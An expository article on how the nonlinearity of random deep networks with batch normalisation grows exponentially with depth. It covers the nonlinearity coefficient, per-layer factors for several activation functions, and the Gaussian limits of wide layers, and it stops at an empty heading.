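# Why nonlinearity compounds exponentially with depth in neural networks, and how the activation function sets the rate

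## Random deep networks and the source of their nonlinearity

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar units called neurons. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes another list, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer after the first works on the results of the previous one. A deep network has many layers. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network step by step until its outputs fit a large set of examples.

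The function a neural network computes can be nearly linear or highly nonlinear. In a linear network, equal changes in the input produce equal changes in the output, whatever the starting point, while a very nonlinear network can give unrelated scores to two almost identical images. A network's design determines much of its nonlinearity before training begins. In wide networks with random starting weights and batch normalisation, a standard component, nonlinearity grows exponentially with the number of layers. The rate of growth depends on the activation function inside each neuron.

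### Layers and activation functions

In a fully connected network, every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. It multiplies each output by a separate number, called a weight, and adds up the products. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to this sum to produce its output. Suppose the previous layer has two neurons with outputs 2 and −1, and the weights are 0.5 and 3. The pre-activation is 0.5 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −2. If the activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron's output is 0.

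The width of a layer is its number of neurons, and the depth of the network is its number of layers. With the weights of layer $l$ in a matrix $W_l$, the outputs of the previous layer in a list $a_{l-1}$ and the activation function written $\phi$, one layer computes

$$z_l = W_l\,a_{l-1}, \qquad a_l = \phi(z_l).$$

Most networks also add a trainable constant to each pre-activation. These constants usually start at zero, so they have no effect on the untrained network. The last layer normally has no activation function, so a network of depth 49 applies $\phi$ only 48 times.

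Without the activation functions, depth would achieve nothing. Two layers in a row would compute

$$W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)\,x = Mx,$$

and since the product of two matrices is again a matrix, a single layer with weights $M$ does the same job. The step works as often as one likes, so 49 linear layers collapse into one. All of a network's nonlinearity therefore comes from $\phi$, and depth matters because it sets how many times the network applies $\phi$.

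Four activation functions will recur:

| Name | Formula | Outputs | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, s)$ | 0 and above | Flat left of zero, slope 1 right of zero, with a corner between |
| tanh | $\dfrac{e^{s}-e^{-s}}{e^{s}+e^{-s}}$ | −1 to 1 | S-curve through the origin, slope 1 at the centre |
| sigmoid | $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$ | 0 to 1 | S-curve through ½, slope ¼ at the centre |
| SELU | $1.0507\,s$ for $s>0$; $1.7581\,(e^{s}-1)$ for $s\le 0$ | above −1.7581 | Straight line on the right, levelling off on the left |

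In *Self-Normalizing Neural Networks*, Klambauer, Unterthiner and colleagues (2017) designed SELU, the scaled exponential linear unit, to keep signals at a steady size without a separate normalization step. They required that pre-activations with mean 0 and variance 1 give outputs with the same mean and variance, and solved the resulting equations for the function's two free constants, 1.0507 and 1.6733, whose product is 1.7581. They also proved that small departures from this mean and variance shrink from layer to layer.

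The sigmoid is a tanh stretched to twice its width, halved in height and raised by a half: $\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} = \frac12 + \frac12\tanh(s/2)$. The stretching makes the curve much straighter near zero. For inputs between −1 and 1, the sigmoid strays from its tangent at zero by at most 0.019, about 4% of its rise over that interval. For tanh, the gap reaches 0.238, about 16% of the rise. But if the sigmoid's inputs are twice as large, it deviates from its tangent exactly as much as tanh did, relative to its rise. So we can't say how nonlinear an activation function is without specifying its inputs, and much of what follows depends on doing so.

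### Random starting weights

Designers start training from random weights because if all weights started at zero, every neuron in a layer would compute the same thing and continue to do so. A common source of these random numbers is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) describe it completely. The standard Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. About 68% of its values lie between −1 and 1, and about 95% between −2 and 2.

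How large the random weights should be took some time to work out. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, set out to explain why plain training from a random start did so poorly in deep networks, and proposed weights whose size depends on the width of the layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, extended the calculation to ReLU. A pre-activation is a sum of $n$ products, where $n$ is the width of the previous layer. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $v$, then

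$$\mathrm{Var}(z_l) = n\,v\;\mathbb{E}[a_{l-1}^2],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. With a fixed $v$, wider layers would produce larger pre-activations. Setting $v = 1/n$ cancels the width. ReLU needs $v = 2/n$, because it wipes out the negative half of its inputs and so halves the average square.

The wrong weight variance does more damage in deeper networks because, as He and colleagues pointed out, rescaling the signal by a factor $\beta$ at each layer rescales it by $\beta^L$ over $L$ layers. Using a variance of $1/n$ instead of the $2/n$ suited to ReLU shrinks the signal by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. In their experiments, a 30-layer network trained with the larger weights but stalled completely with the smaller ones, while a 22-layer network learned with either.

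Exponential growth and decay with depth were thus familiar long before anyone applied the idea to nonlinearity. But these calculations concern only the size of the signal, and choosing the weights so that $\beta = 1$ easily keeps that size from growing or shrinking.

### Batch normalisation

A more direct way to control the size of the signal is to measure it and divide it out. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) did this at every neuron, immediately before the activation function. Networks are trained on batches, small groups of examples processed together. For each neuron, batch normalisation takes the pre-activations across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

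If a neuron's pre-activations on a batch of four inputs are 1, 3, 3 and 9, their mean is 4. The differences from the mean are −3, −1, −1 and 5, and the average of their squares is (9 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3. After normalisation the values are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67, with mean 0 and variance 1.

ReLU leaves the original numbers 1, 3, 3 and 9 unchanged because they are all positive, so without normalisation the neuron is linear on this batch. After normalisation, ReLU returns 0, 0, 0 and 1.67. Centring the inputs on zero puts some on each side of ReLU's corner, so every neuron in every layer now contributes some nonlinearity. Normalisation has the opposite effect with a sigmoid, because most normalised inputs fall on the nearly straight middle of the curve. Ioffe and Szegedy saw this as a drawback, so they gave each neuron a trainable scale and shift after the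 normalisation, which let training undo it where that helped.

The normalisation also means that the size of an untrained layer's weights doesn't affect its output. If all the weights of the neuron above are multiplied by ten, its pre-activations become 10, 30, 30 and 90, with mean 40 and standard deviation 30, but the normalised values stay the same. Rescaling the weights, which is an easy way to stop signals from exploding, therefore cannot make such a network more or less nonlinear.

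### Why study a network before training

Untrained networks are far easier to analyse than trained ones because their weights are independent random numbers from a known distribution, whereas training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data. Studying untrained networks is also useful for choosing a design. Philipp (2021) found in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, a book-length study of network design, that under the popular schemes for random weights a network behaves in almost the same way whichever numbers are drawn. The 'untrained' properties of a network therefore depend almost entirely on its design, and a designer can work them out before training.

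This would matter less if training erased the starting state. Philipp held that properties such as nonlinearity seldom change dramatically during training. More recent evidence on whether networks retain their starting state is mixed. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers from starting weights of 25 different sizes. Their training procedures included stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights in small steps that reduce the error on one batch at a time. With small steps, it fitted at least 99.5% of the training images from every start, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights down to 58.6% for the largest. With Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, the spread was only 4.3 percentage points, and with a well-tuned version of the basic procedure it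 disappeared.

These results are only indirect evidence about nonlinearity. The classifiers used batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of the weights' size, so all 25 starting points should have computed nearly the same function. The slow procedure preserved the size of the weights, but the experiment did not compare different degrees of initial nonlinearity. Training also leaves the activation function in place, no matter how much it changes the weights.

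### The claim and its premises

The exact claim uses a covariance matrix, which describes how a list of numbers varies across the data. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and each other entry measures how much two of the numbers rise and fall together. The sum of the diagonal is the average squared distance of the list from its mean, which measures the total spread.

The Jacobian at a given input is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. For the linear network $Mx$, the Jacobian is $M$ at every input. For a single layer $\phi(Wx)$, it is $W$ with each row multiplied by the slope of $\phi$ at that neuron's pre-activation. With ReLU, a neuron's row is zero when its pre-activation is negative, so which rows are zero depends on the input.

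George Philipp and Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University claimed in 2018 that nonlinearity compounds exponentially with depth, at a rate set by the activation function. They defined a nonlinearity coefficient, which uses the Jacobian to measure a network's average sensitivity to small changes in its input, scaled by the spread of the inputs and divided by the spread of the outputs. It equals 1 for a linear network. The per-layer factor is the same coefficient computed for a single activation function on standard Gaussian inputs. They found it to be about 1.21 for ReLU, 1.09 for tanh, 1.04 for SELU and 1.02 for sigmoid.

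They predicted the coefficient of an untrained network of depth 49 with batch normalisation by raising the per-layer factor to the 48th power. For ReLU this gives 9,793, while the measured median over ten random draws of the weights was 7,376. Prediction and measurement agreed to within about 36% for six of the eight activation functions they tried, with coefficients ranging from about 2 to more than $10^{17}$. They concluded that "nonlinearity compounds exponentially" and that the choice of activation function largely determines the total.

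Per-layer factors compound like interest, so small differences between them become large over many layers. Over 48 layers, a factor of 1.02 compounds to about 2.6 and a factor of 1.2 to about 6,300. The total takes 35 layers to double at 1.02 per layer, but fewer than four at 1.2. Raising the factor from 1.20 to 1.21 increases the 48-layer total by about half. The ReLU measurement is therefore closer to the prediction than its total suggests. The measured total of 7,376 is a quarter below the predicted one, but it corresponds to a per-layer factor of 1.204 instead of 1.211.

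Three premises carry the argument, and each could fail:

- The coefficient has to be a sound measure of nonlinearity. Slopes can grow for reasons that have nothing to do with bending, for instance because someone multiplies all the outputs by ten, and a good measure must ignore such changes.
- Pre-activations have to follow the same Gaussian distribution at every depth. Batch normalisation supplies the fixed mean and variance, and the bell shape comes from adding up many independently weighted terms. Without this, a tanh in layer 40 might receive inputs a hundred times larger than a tanh in layer 5, and no single factor could describe both.
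- The factors of successive layers have to multiply. If each ReLU layer merely added its excess of 0.21 to the total, 48 of them would bring the coefficient to about 11.

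## Measuring how nonlinear a network is

A tangent to a linear function matches it everywhere, so the function's value and slope at one input determine the whole function. For any other function, a tangent is usually accurate only near the point where it touches. One way to measure a function's nonlinearity is to compare the region where a tangent is accurate with the full spread of the inputs. The smaller the region, the more nonlinear the function. Philipp and Carbonell based their coefficient on this idea, using a shortcut to avoid measuring the regions directly.

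### A sine curve

For inputs between −π and π, the outputs of $\sin s$ lie between −1 and 1. The slope at $s=0$ is 1, so the tangent there is the line $y=s$. When $s$ is below −1 or above 1, this line gives values that the sine never takes, so it must be wrong there. Between −1 and 1 it approximates the sine well, with an error of at most 0.16. The tangent therefore works on an interval of width 2, about a third of the domain, which is about 6.28 wide.

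At $s=\pi/3$ the slope is ½, and the tangent stays within the sine's range for an interval of width 4. But the tangent approximates the sine poorly over much of that interval. At $s=-1$, for example, the tangent is −0.16 and the sine is −0.84. The interval is therefore only a rough upper limit on how far a tangent is accurate.

Its width is the width of the range divided by the slope. The number of such intervals needed to cover the domain is

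$$\frac{\text{width of domain}}{\text{width of range}}\times|f'(s)|,$$

or 3.14 at $s=0$ and 1.57 at $s=\pi/3$. To get one number for the whole curve, we have to average over $s$. The plain average is 2, because the sine's total rise and fall is twice the height of its range. Unfortunately, any curve that never turns back gets exactly 1 this way, however bent it is. ReLU on inputs from −1 to 1 has slope 0 on one half and 1 on the other, so the average slope is ½. The domain is twice as wide as the range, and the result is 1, the same as for a straight line.

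Philipp therefore squared the slopes before averaging and took the square root afterwards, so that uneven slopes raise the result. Only straight lines get 1. ReLU now gets √2, or 1.41, the sine gets 2.22, and a sine that oscillates four times as fast gets 8.89.

### The coefficient

A network has many inputs and outputs, and its data have no sharp boundaries, so the coefficient uses the spread of the data instead of the widths of the domain and range. Let $x$ be an input drawn at random from the data, $f(x)$ the network's output and $J(x)$ the Jacobian at $x$. The covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs are $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_f$, and the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

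Now take a random displacement $\delta$ with mean zero and the same covariance as the inputs, so that it is typically as large as the spread of the data. The linear approximation at $x$ predicts that the output will change by $J(x)\delta$. The average squared length of this change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(x)\delta\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J(x)\,\delta\delta^{T}J(x)^{T}\big)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J(x)\,\mathrm{Cov}_x\,J(x)^{T}\big).$$

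Dividing this by the total spread of the actual outputs, $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathrm{Cov}_f)$, and taking the square root gives the nonlinearity coefficient:

$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J(x)\,\mathrm{Cov}_x\,J(x)^{T}\big)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathrm{Cov}_f)}}.$$

If the coefficient is 100, the linear approximations predict output changes 100 times larger than the spread of the real outputs, so they must typically become inaccurate about a hundredth of the way across the data.

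For a linear map $f(x)=Mx+b$, the Jacobian is $M$ everywhere, and the output covariance is $M\,\mathrm{Cov}_x\,M^{T}$. The numerator and denominator are therefore equal, so the coefficient is 1 for any data distribution, as long as the outputs vary. For any network, multiplying the outputs by ten multiplies both the numerator and denominator by 100, and adding a constant to the outputs changes neither, so the coefficient stays the same in both cases.

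The input covariance must be inside the trace, between the two Jacobians. Suppose a network has two independent inputs with variances 1 and 0.01. If we instead multiplied the squared size of the Jacobian by the average input variance, the function that returns the first input would score 0.71 and the function that returns the second would score 7.1, though both are linear. Philipp found that this simpler version was still almost exact for most untrained fully connected networks. It failed for convolutional networks, which process images patch by patch and respond to the correlations between neighbouring pixels.

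With batch normalisation, the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Philipp and Carbonell therefore treated a whole batch as one long input, so that the Jacobian includes the effect of each image on the outputs for all the others.

The sine has a simple coefficient when its inputs are standard Gaussian. For $\sin(\omega s)$, the average squared slope is $\omega^2(1+e^{-2\omega^2})/2$ and the variance of the output is $(1-e^{-2\omega^2})/2$, so

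$$\mathrm{NLC}=\omega\sqrt{\frac{1+e^{-2\omega^2}}{1-e^{-2\omega^2}}}.$$

This gives a coefficient of 1.01 for $\omega=0.5$, where most inputs fall on the nearly straight middle of the curve, and 1.15 for $\omega=1$. From about $\omega=2$, the coefficient is practically equal to $\omega$.

### Results for Gaussian inputs

Philipp proved three general results for inputs with a Gaussian distribution:

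- The coefficient is at least 1, and it equals 1 only for linear functions.
- If the best linear fit to the function is zero, the coefficient is at least √2. The function $s^2-1$ attains this minimum: its average squared slope is 4 and its variance is 2.
- The square of the coefficient depends on how badly the best linear fit does. Let $p$ be the share of the output variance that this fit misses, and $N$ the coefficient of the part left over when we subtract the fit. Then

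$$\mathrm{NLC}^2=(1-p)+p\,N^2.$$

For a single output and standard Gaussian inputs, the lower bound of 1 is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a classical result that a function's variance never exceeds its average squared slope.

For example, the linear part of $s+\tfrac12(s^2-1)$ has variance 1 and the remainder has variance ½, so $p=\tfrac13$. The remainder has $N^2=2$, so the formula with $p$ gives $\tfrac23+\tfrac13\times2=\tfrac43$. Direct calculation gives the same value, since the slope is $1+s$, its average square is 2, and 2 divided by the total variance of 1.5 is 4/3.

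The part left over has no linear component, so $N^2$ is at least 2 and therefore $p\le\mathrm{NLC}^2-1$. A coefficient of 1.1 guarantees that the best linear fit misses at most 21% of the variance. A high coefficient, however, can mean either that a function is far from any straight line or that it is close to one but very rough. For example, $s+0.01414\,\sin(1000s)$ is a straight line with a fine ripple. The best linear fit misses only 0.01% of its variance, but the ripple is so steep that the coefficient is about 10.

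### Sensitivity to noise

The NLC also measures how sensitive a network is to input noise. If we divide the random displacement $\delta$ by the NLC, the linear approximation predicts an output change as large, on average, as the spread of the outputs. Random noise about 1/NLC times the spread of the inputs is therefore enough to corrupt the output. For an NLC of 1,000, this is 0.1% of the spread, a change that would almost certainly be invisible in a photograph. For the untrained 49-layer ReLU networks, which have a median NLC of 7,376, it is about 0.014%.

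This prediction assumes that the linear approximation holds until the output has changed substantially. Philipp tested the prediction by blending increasing amounts of Gaussian noise into the training inputs of networks that had been trained to make as few errors as possible on those inputs. The error rate barely changed for some networks and rose to the level of random guessing for others. For each amount of noise, the boundary between these outcomes lay near the predicted value of the coefficient. This sensitivity to noise is the proposed link between the coefficient and errors on new data.

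### A check against measured regions

The coefficient is a shortcut for estimating the size of the regions where linear approximations work, and its definition doesn't guarantee that it matches the true size. For example, the rippled line's tangents typically fail within a few thousandths of the inputs' spread, while a coefficient of 10 would imply about a tenth.

In 2018 Philipp and Carbonell measured the regions directly in untrained, fully connected networks with randomly chosen designs. They moved a batch of inputs in a random direction, starting with a step of one billionth of the inputs' spread and lengthening it by about 26% at a time. At each step they compared the actual change in the outputs, along a random output direction, with the change the linear approximation predicted. They stopped when the two differed by more than a factor of two. Their direct measure of nonlinearity was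 the reciprocal of the distance reached, in units of the inputs' spread. They took the median of 1,000 such measurements for each network, and it closely matched the coefficient.

Philipp repeated the comparison with a slightly different measure on 750 fully connected designs, excluding those too nonlinear to measure. Before training, the coefficient again agreed closely with the measured nonlinearity, with no outliers, though it was somewhat too low. The gap was larger after training. A factor of two is a generous tolerance, and a stricter one would give smaller regions. Still, the agreement means that linear approximations in these random networks tend to behave like the sine's tangent at zero, staying roughly right until they leave the range of the outputs.

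The typical width of these regions is different from their volume. If a function of ten inputs has regions half as wide as the data, covering the data takes roughly $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, regions.

A single average can also hide differences between directions. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports how far one can move from an image of a handwritten digit before the linear approximation and the true output point in noticeably different directions. In an untrained network, this distance was between 0.2 and 0.4 in every direction tested. In a trained network, it was about 0.4 in the directions the output was most sensitive to and about 1.2 in those it was least sensitive to. This one experiment, with 50 images, suggests that an average over directions summarizes an untrained network better than a trained one.

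### Why gradient size is a poor substitute

Researchers have long used the size of gradients to diagnose problems in deep networks. The gradient here is the list of rates at which the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, changes with each input. The numerator of the coefficient resembles a squared gradient, but large gradients don't necessarily mean a highly nonlinear network, because gradient size also depends on choices unrelated to nonlinearity.

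If a network begins with a linear layer followed by batch normalisation, multiplying all the inputs by ten doesn't change the outputs, because the normalisation cancels the scaling. Each gradient with respect to the inputs becomes ten times smaller, but the coefficient stays the same because the squared Jacobian shrinks by a factor of 100 and the input covariance grows by the same factor. Philipp and Carbonell trained a five-layer ReLU network of this kind on rescaled inputs and found that its error on new data did not change either.

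Other changes can alter the gradient without changing the network's behaviour. Some people define the squared error with a factor of ½ and others without it, which changes the gradient by a factor of two. Copying every input four times and adjusting the first layer's weights to compensate halves the typical size of the gradient's entries. Neither change affects the coefficient.

Gradients can also stay the same while a function becomes more erratic. The sawtooth activation function zigzags between straight segments with slopes of 1 and −1. If its period is $p$, it rises to $p/4$ and falls to $-p/4$, so a shorter period makes the teeth both narrower and lower. The slope has size 1 at every point except the corners, whatever the period. When the period is short compared with the spread of the inputs, the outputs are spread almost evenly between $-p/4$ and $p/4$, with variance $p^2/48$. For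 standard Gaussian inputs the coefficient is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{p^2/48}}\approx\frac{6.9}{p}.$$

The coefficient is about 69 for a period of 0.1 and 690 for a period of 0.01. With a very long period, almost all inputs fall on the central straight segment and the coefficient is close to 1. Philipp and Carbonell also found that the coefficient of two-layer networks rose as they shortened the period, while the gradients stayed stable. Gradient size doesn't measure this nonlinearity, which shows up in the shrinking spread of the outputs.

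Gradients are still informative when the terms they omit are nearly constant. This is the case in fully connected networks with standardised inputs, outputs of a fixed size and little neuron bias, meaning that the neurons' average outputs are not large compared with their variation. Philipp found that gradient size was roughly proportional to the coefficient in such networks.

### Dependence on the data and the weights

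How nonlinear a function is depends on its inputs, as with tanh and the sigmoid, so the coefficient is defined for a function and an input distribution together. The lower bound of 1 also requires Gaussian inputs. If the data form two separate clusters and a network returns 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other, its Jacobian is zero at every data point. The coefficient is then 0, although no linear function behaves this way. A well-trained classifier might come close to this.

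For untrained networks, the choice between real data and Gaussian noise seems to matter little. Philipp computed the coefficients of the 750 fully connected designs on real data, including photographs and handwritten digits, and on Gaussian noise. Before training, the two values were almost identical, except for some designs that combined squaring activation functions with batch normalisation. After training, their correlation was still around 0.9, but some networks had coefficients below 1 on real data.

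The coefficient also describes only the function a network computes with its current weights, not the range of functions its architecture can represent. A two-layer ReLU network with batch normalisation starts with a low coefficient of about 1.22, but with enough neurons and suitable weights, a two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, including very erratic ones.

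### Other definitions

Nonlinearity can be defined in several ways, and Philipp and Carbonell did not claim that theirs was the only correct one. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) defines an activation function's "coefficient of non-linearity", which equals $p$, the share of variance that the best linear fit misses under Gaussian inputs. This coefficient always lies between 0 and 1, so it barely distinguishes a fast sine from a much faster one.

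Another approach is to measure how much the Jacobian varies between inputs, since a linear function has the same Jacobian everywhere. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) measures nonlinearity this way in models that predict brain responses. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses the ratio of the variation to the average to check that a trained network is not linear. This ratio was 0.66 for the trained network and nearly zero for a version in which every pre-activation was positive, which makes ReLU linear.

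Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, proposed an affinity score for each activation function in a network. They stretch and shift the distribution of the function's inputs to match the distribution of its outputs as well as possible, then measure the remaining mismatch. A linear function scores 1, and lower scores mean more nonlinearity. Like the nonlinearity coefficient, the score depends on the range of the inputs, and it rates ReLU as more nonlinear than tanh or sigmoid on the same inputs. Because the score compares only distributions, it can miss nonlinearity in functions that go up and down. For example, a sawtooth scores 1 on evenly spread inputs that cover whole periods, because its outputs are also evenly spread.

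The sawtooth separates these measures clearly:

| Measure | Value for a linear function | Sawtooth as its period shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity coefficient | 1 | Grows without limit |
| Average size of the slope | Any value | Stays at 1 |
| Standard deviation of the slope | 0 | Settles at 1 |
| Share of variance missed by the best linear fit | 0 | Approaches 1 |
| Affinity score (evenly spread inputs, whole periods) | 1 | Stays at 1 |

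Bouniot and colleagues objected that the nonlinearity coefficient requires a differentiable network, which rules out most ReLU networks. This seems too strict, because ReLU lacks a slope only at its corner, and training relies on the same slopes. The objection does apply to activation functions with jumps. A step function has slope zero everywhere except at its jump, so its coefficient would be 0. Bouniot and colleagues also found no published code for the coefficient and no study that had reproduced the results. The lack of code and replication matters more for the experiments, which come from Philipp and Carbonell's own work, than for the theorems, which anyone can check on paper.

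## Why pre-activations are close to Gaussian

The per-layer factor is the same at every depth only if the pre-activations have a standard Gaussian distribution in every layer. Their distribution is bell-shaped because the weights are random.

### A single layer

Take one input, and call the previous layer's outputs for it $a_1,\dots,a_n$. A neuron in the next layer computes

$$z=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,a_j,$$

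where the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2/n$. The usual choice for ReLU is $\sigma^2=2$.

According to the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual terms, as long as no small group of them dominates the sum. Suppose every output is 1 and every weight is $1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$ with equal probability. For $n=1$, the pre-activation is 1 or −1. For $n=4$, it takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, which is roughly a bell curve. For $n=100$, it takes 101 closely spaced values, and their probabilities closely follow a Gaussian curve.

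The Gaussian has mean 0 and variance

$$q=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j^2,$$

so the only thing that matters about the previous layer is the average square of its outputs. If the weights are themselves Gaussian, then $z$ is exactly Gaussian at any width once we know $q$. The trouble is that $q$ depends on the random weights of the earlier layers.

### From layer to layer

In the first layer the input is fixed, so with Gaussian weights the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian. They are also independent, because each neuron has its own weights. The outputs $\phi(z_j)$ are therefore independent draws from a single distribution, and as the layer gets wider, the average of their squares converges to its expected value. This makes $q$ constant for the second layer, so in the limit its pre-activations are Gaussian with variance $q$. They are also independent in the limit, because only randomness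 in $q$ could make them dependent. The third layer then receives the same kind of input as the second, and the argument repeats.

It also works for several inputs at once. The pre-activations of one neuron for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are jointly Gaussian in the limit, and their covariance $K$ follows a recursion:

$$K_{l+1}(x,x')=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big],$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are Gaussian, with the variances and covariance that $K_l$ assigns to the two inputs.

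A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Radford Neal showed in the mid-1990s that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs) becomes a Gaussian process as that layer grows. Alexander Matthews and colleagues extended the result to deep networks in 2018. This was harder than the argument above suggests, because that argument makes each layer infinitely wide before moving on to the next, while all the layers of a real network have finite width at once. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) starts from a later version of the theorem in which all the widths grow together. That version allows non-Gaussian weights, as long as the averages of all their powers are finite.

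### Over the weights or over the data

The theorem describes how a pre-activation would vary if we fixed the input and repeatedly drew new weights. The nonlinearity coefficient instead averages over the data in a single network with fixed weights. A pre-activation can be Gaussian over the weights without being Gaussian over the data.

For example, suppose a network has one input, which is always 1 or −1, and its first-layer weights are standard Gaussian. For either input, each first-layer pre-activation is standard Gaussian over the weights. But if a neuron's weight is 0.3, its pre-activation is always 0.3 or −0.3, so its distribution over the data isn't Gaussian, however wide the layer is.

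Richer data behave better. Suppose that every input has the same variance $q$ in the limiting Gaussian process and that any two different inputs have the same correlation $c$, which is at least 0. We can then write the pre-activation of neuron $i$ as

$$z_i(x)=\sqrt{qc}\;m_i+\sqrt{q(1-c)}\;\varepsilon_i(x).$$

Here $m_i$ is a standard Gaussian that we draw once for each neuron, and $\varepsilon_i(x)$ is another that we draw again for each input. The variance for one input is $qc+q(1-c)=q$, and the covariance between two inputs is $qc$, as required. Once the weights are fixed, so is $m_i$, and the neuron's pre-activation is Gaussian over the data with mean $\sqrt{qc}\,m_i$ and variance $q(1-c)$. All neurons in the layer have the same variance, but each has its own mean.

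In 2021 Philipp proved that, under practical conditions, each neuron in a wide, untrained, fully connected layer is Gaussian over the data. Its mean depends on the random weights and is itself Gaussian across neurons.

The random means can be large. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and the first-layer pre-activations are standard Gaussian. ReLU turns these into outputs with a mean of 0.40 and an average square of ½. With $\sigma^2=2$, the next layer has $q=1$ and $c=1/\pi$, or about 0.32. The neurons' means then have a standard deviation of 0.56, while each neuron's pre-activation has a standard deviation of 0.83 over the data. A neuron whose mean is two standard deviations above zero, at 1.13, has a positive pre-activation for about 91% of the data. ReLU leaves those values unchanged, so this neuron is nearly linear. A neuron with a mean of −1.13 outputs zero for about 91% of the data,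 so no single factor describes both neurons.

Batch normalisation removes each neuron's mean and scale, which leaves only $\varepsilon_i(x)$. Every neuron in every layer then has a standard Gaussian distribution over the data, whatever the values of $q$ and $c$. The compounding argument depends on this property.

Philipp and Carbonell, who first made the argument in 2018, justified this premise in one sentence by appealing to the central limit theorem. But applying the theorem to the random weights doesn't show that a neuron's pre-activations are Gaussian over the data, because that distribution also depends on the data themselves. If the data form two tight clusters, the distribution for a typical first-layer neuron has two peaks. If some inputs have a much larger $q$ than others, a neuron's distribution over the data is a mixture of wide and narrow Gaussians, so extreme values are more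 common than under a single Gaussian. Batch normalisation can't fix either problem, because it shifts and rescales the distribution without changing its shape.

### How errors build up with depth

In a layer of finite width, the average of the squares doesn't settle completely. For a plain ReLU network with Gaussian weights, we can work out how much it varies. If $z$ has variance $q$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2$ has mean $q/2$ and variance $5q^2/4$. The next layer's $q$ is $2/n$ times the sum of $n$ such terms, so its mean is the old $q$ and its variance is

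$$\frac{4}{n^2}\times n\times\frac{5q^2}{4}=\frac{5q^2}{n}.$$

Each layer thus multiplies $q$ by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. The factors are independent across layers, so the variances of their logarithms add, and after $L$ layers the logarithm of $q$ has a variance of about $5L/n$. Doubling the depth therefore increases this variance as much as halving the width.

For 48 layers of 1,000 neurons, this variance is 0.24, so the typical size of the pre-activations, $\sqrt q$, varies by a factor of about 1.3 up or down from one draw of the weights to the next. With 100 neurons per layer, the factor is about 2.2. Over many draws, a pre-activation therefore follows a mixture of Gaussians of different widths.

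This calculation agrees with the exact limit for ReLU, which Celli quotes in a review of earlier work. If depth and width grow in a fixed ratio, the output for one input converges to a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent random scale. The logarithm of that scale has variance $5L/4n$, a quarter of the variance for $q$, because the scale corresponds to the square root of $q$. The output is Gaussian only if the ratio of depth to width goes to zero.

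According to *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026), the infinite-width approximation generally breaks down in fully connected networks once depth is proportional to width. It fails much sooner in recurrent networks because they apply the same weights at every step, and so amplify the same directions repeatedly, whereas feedforward networks have independent weights in every layer. In linear recurrent networks with complex-valued weights, large deviations from the approximation appear when the number of steps reaches roughly the square root of the width. At a width of 100, Seleznova's exact formula puts the average squared signal after 30 steps at about nine times its infinite-width value.

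Other theorems quantify how far a finite network is from its Gaussian limit. A common measure is the Kolmogorov distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of falling below the same value. For Gaussian weights and a fixed depth, this distance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The random errors in $q$ are larger, of order $1/\sqrt n$, but they are positive about as often as negative, and their first-order effects on the distribution of $z$ cancel.

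Celli proved an upper bound of order $1/\sqrt n$, with explicit constants, for much more general weights. The bound requires the activation function to have a bounded slope and the network to add random Gaussian constants to its pre-activations. It also covers networks whose depth grows with their width, but only if the depth grows no faster than about the cube root of $\log_2 n$. Taken literally, this condition would require a width of more than $2^{221{,}000}$ for 48 hidden layers, which reflects the generality of the proof more than the behaviour of networks. For ReLU with Gaussian weights, a separate bound by Celli goes to zero whenever the ratio of depth to width does.

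These results all concern the distribution over the weights in networks without batch normalisation. If a random fluctuation makes the pre-activations of all inputs 30% larger, batch normalisation cancels it, but differences in scale between inputs remain. The figures for plain ReLU networks therefore probably overstate the error that matters for compounding.

### Wolinski and Arbel's challenge

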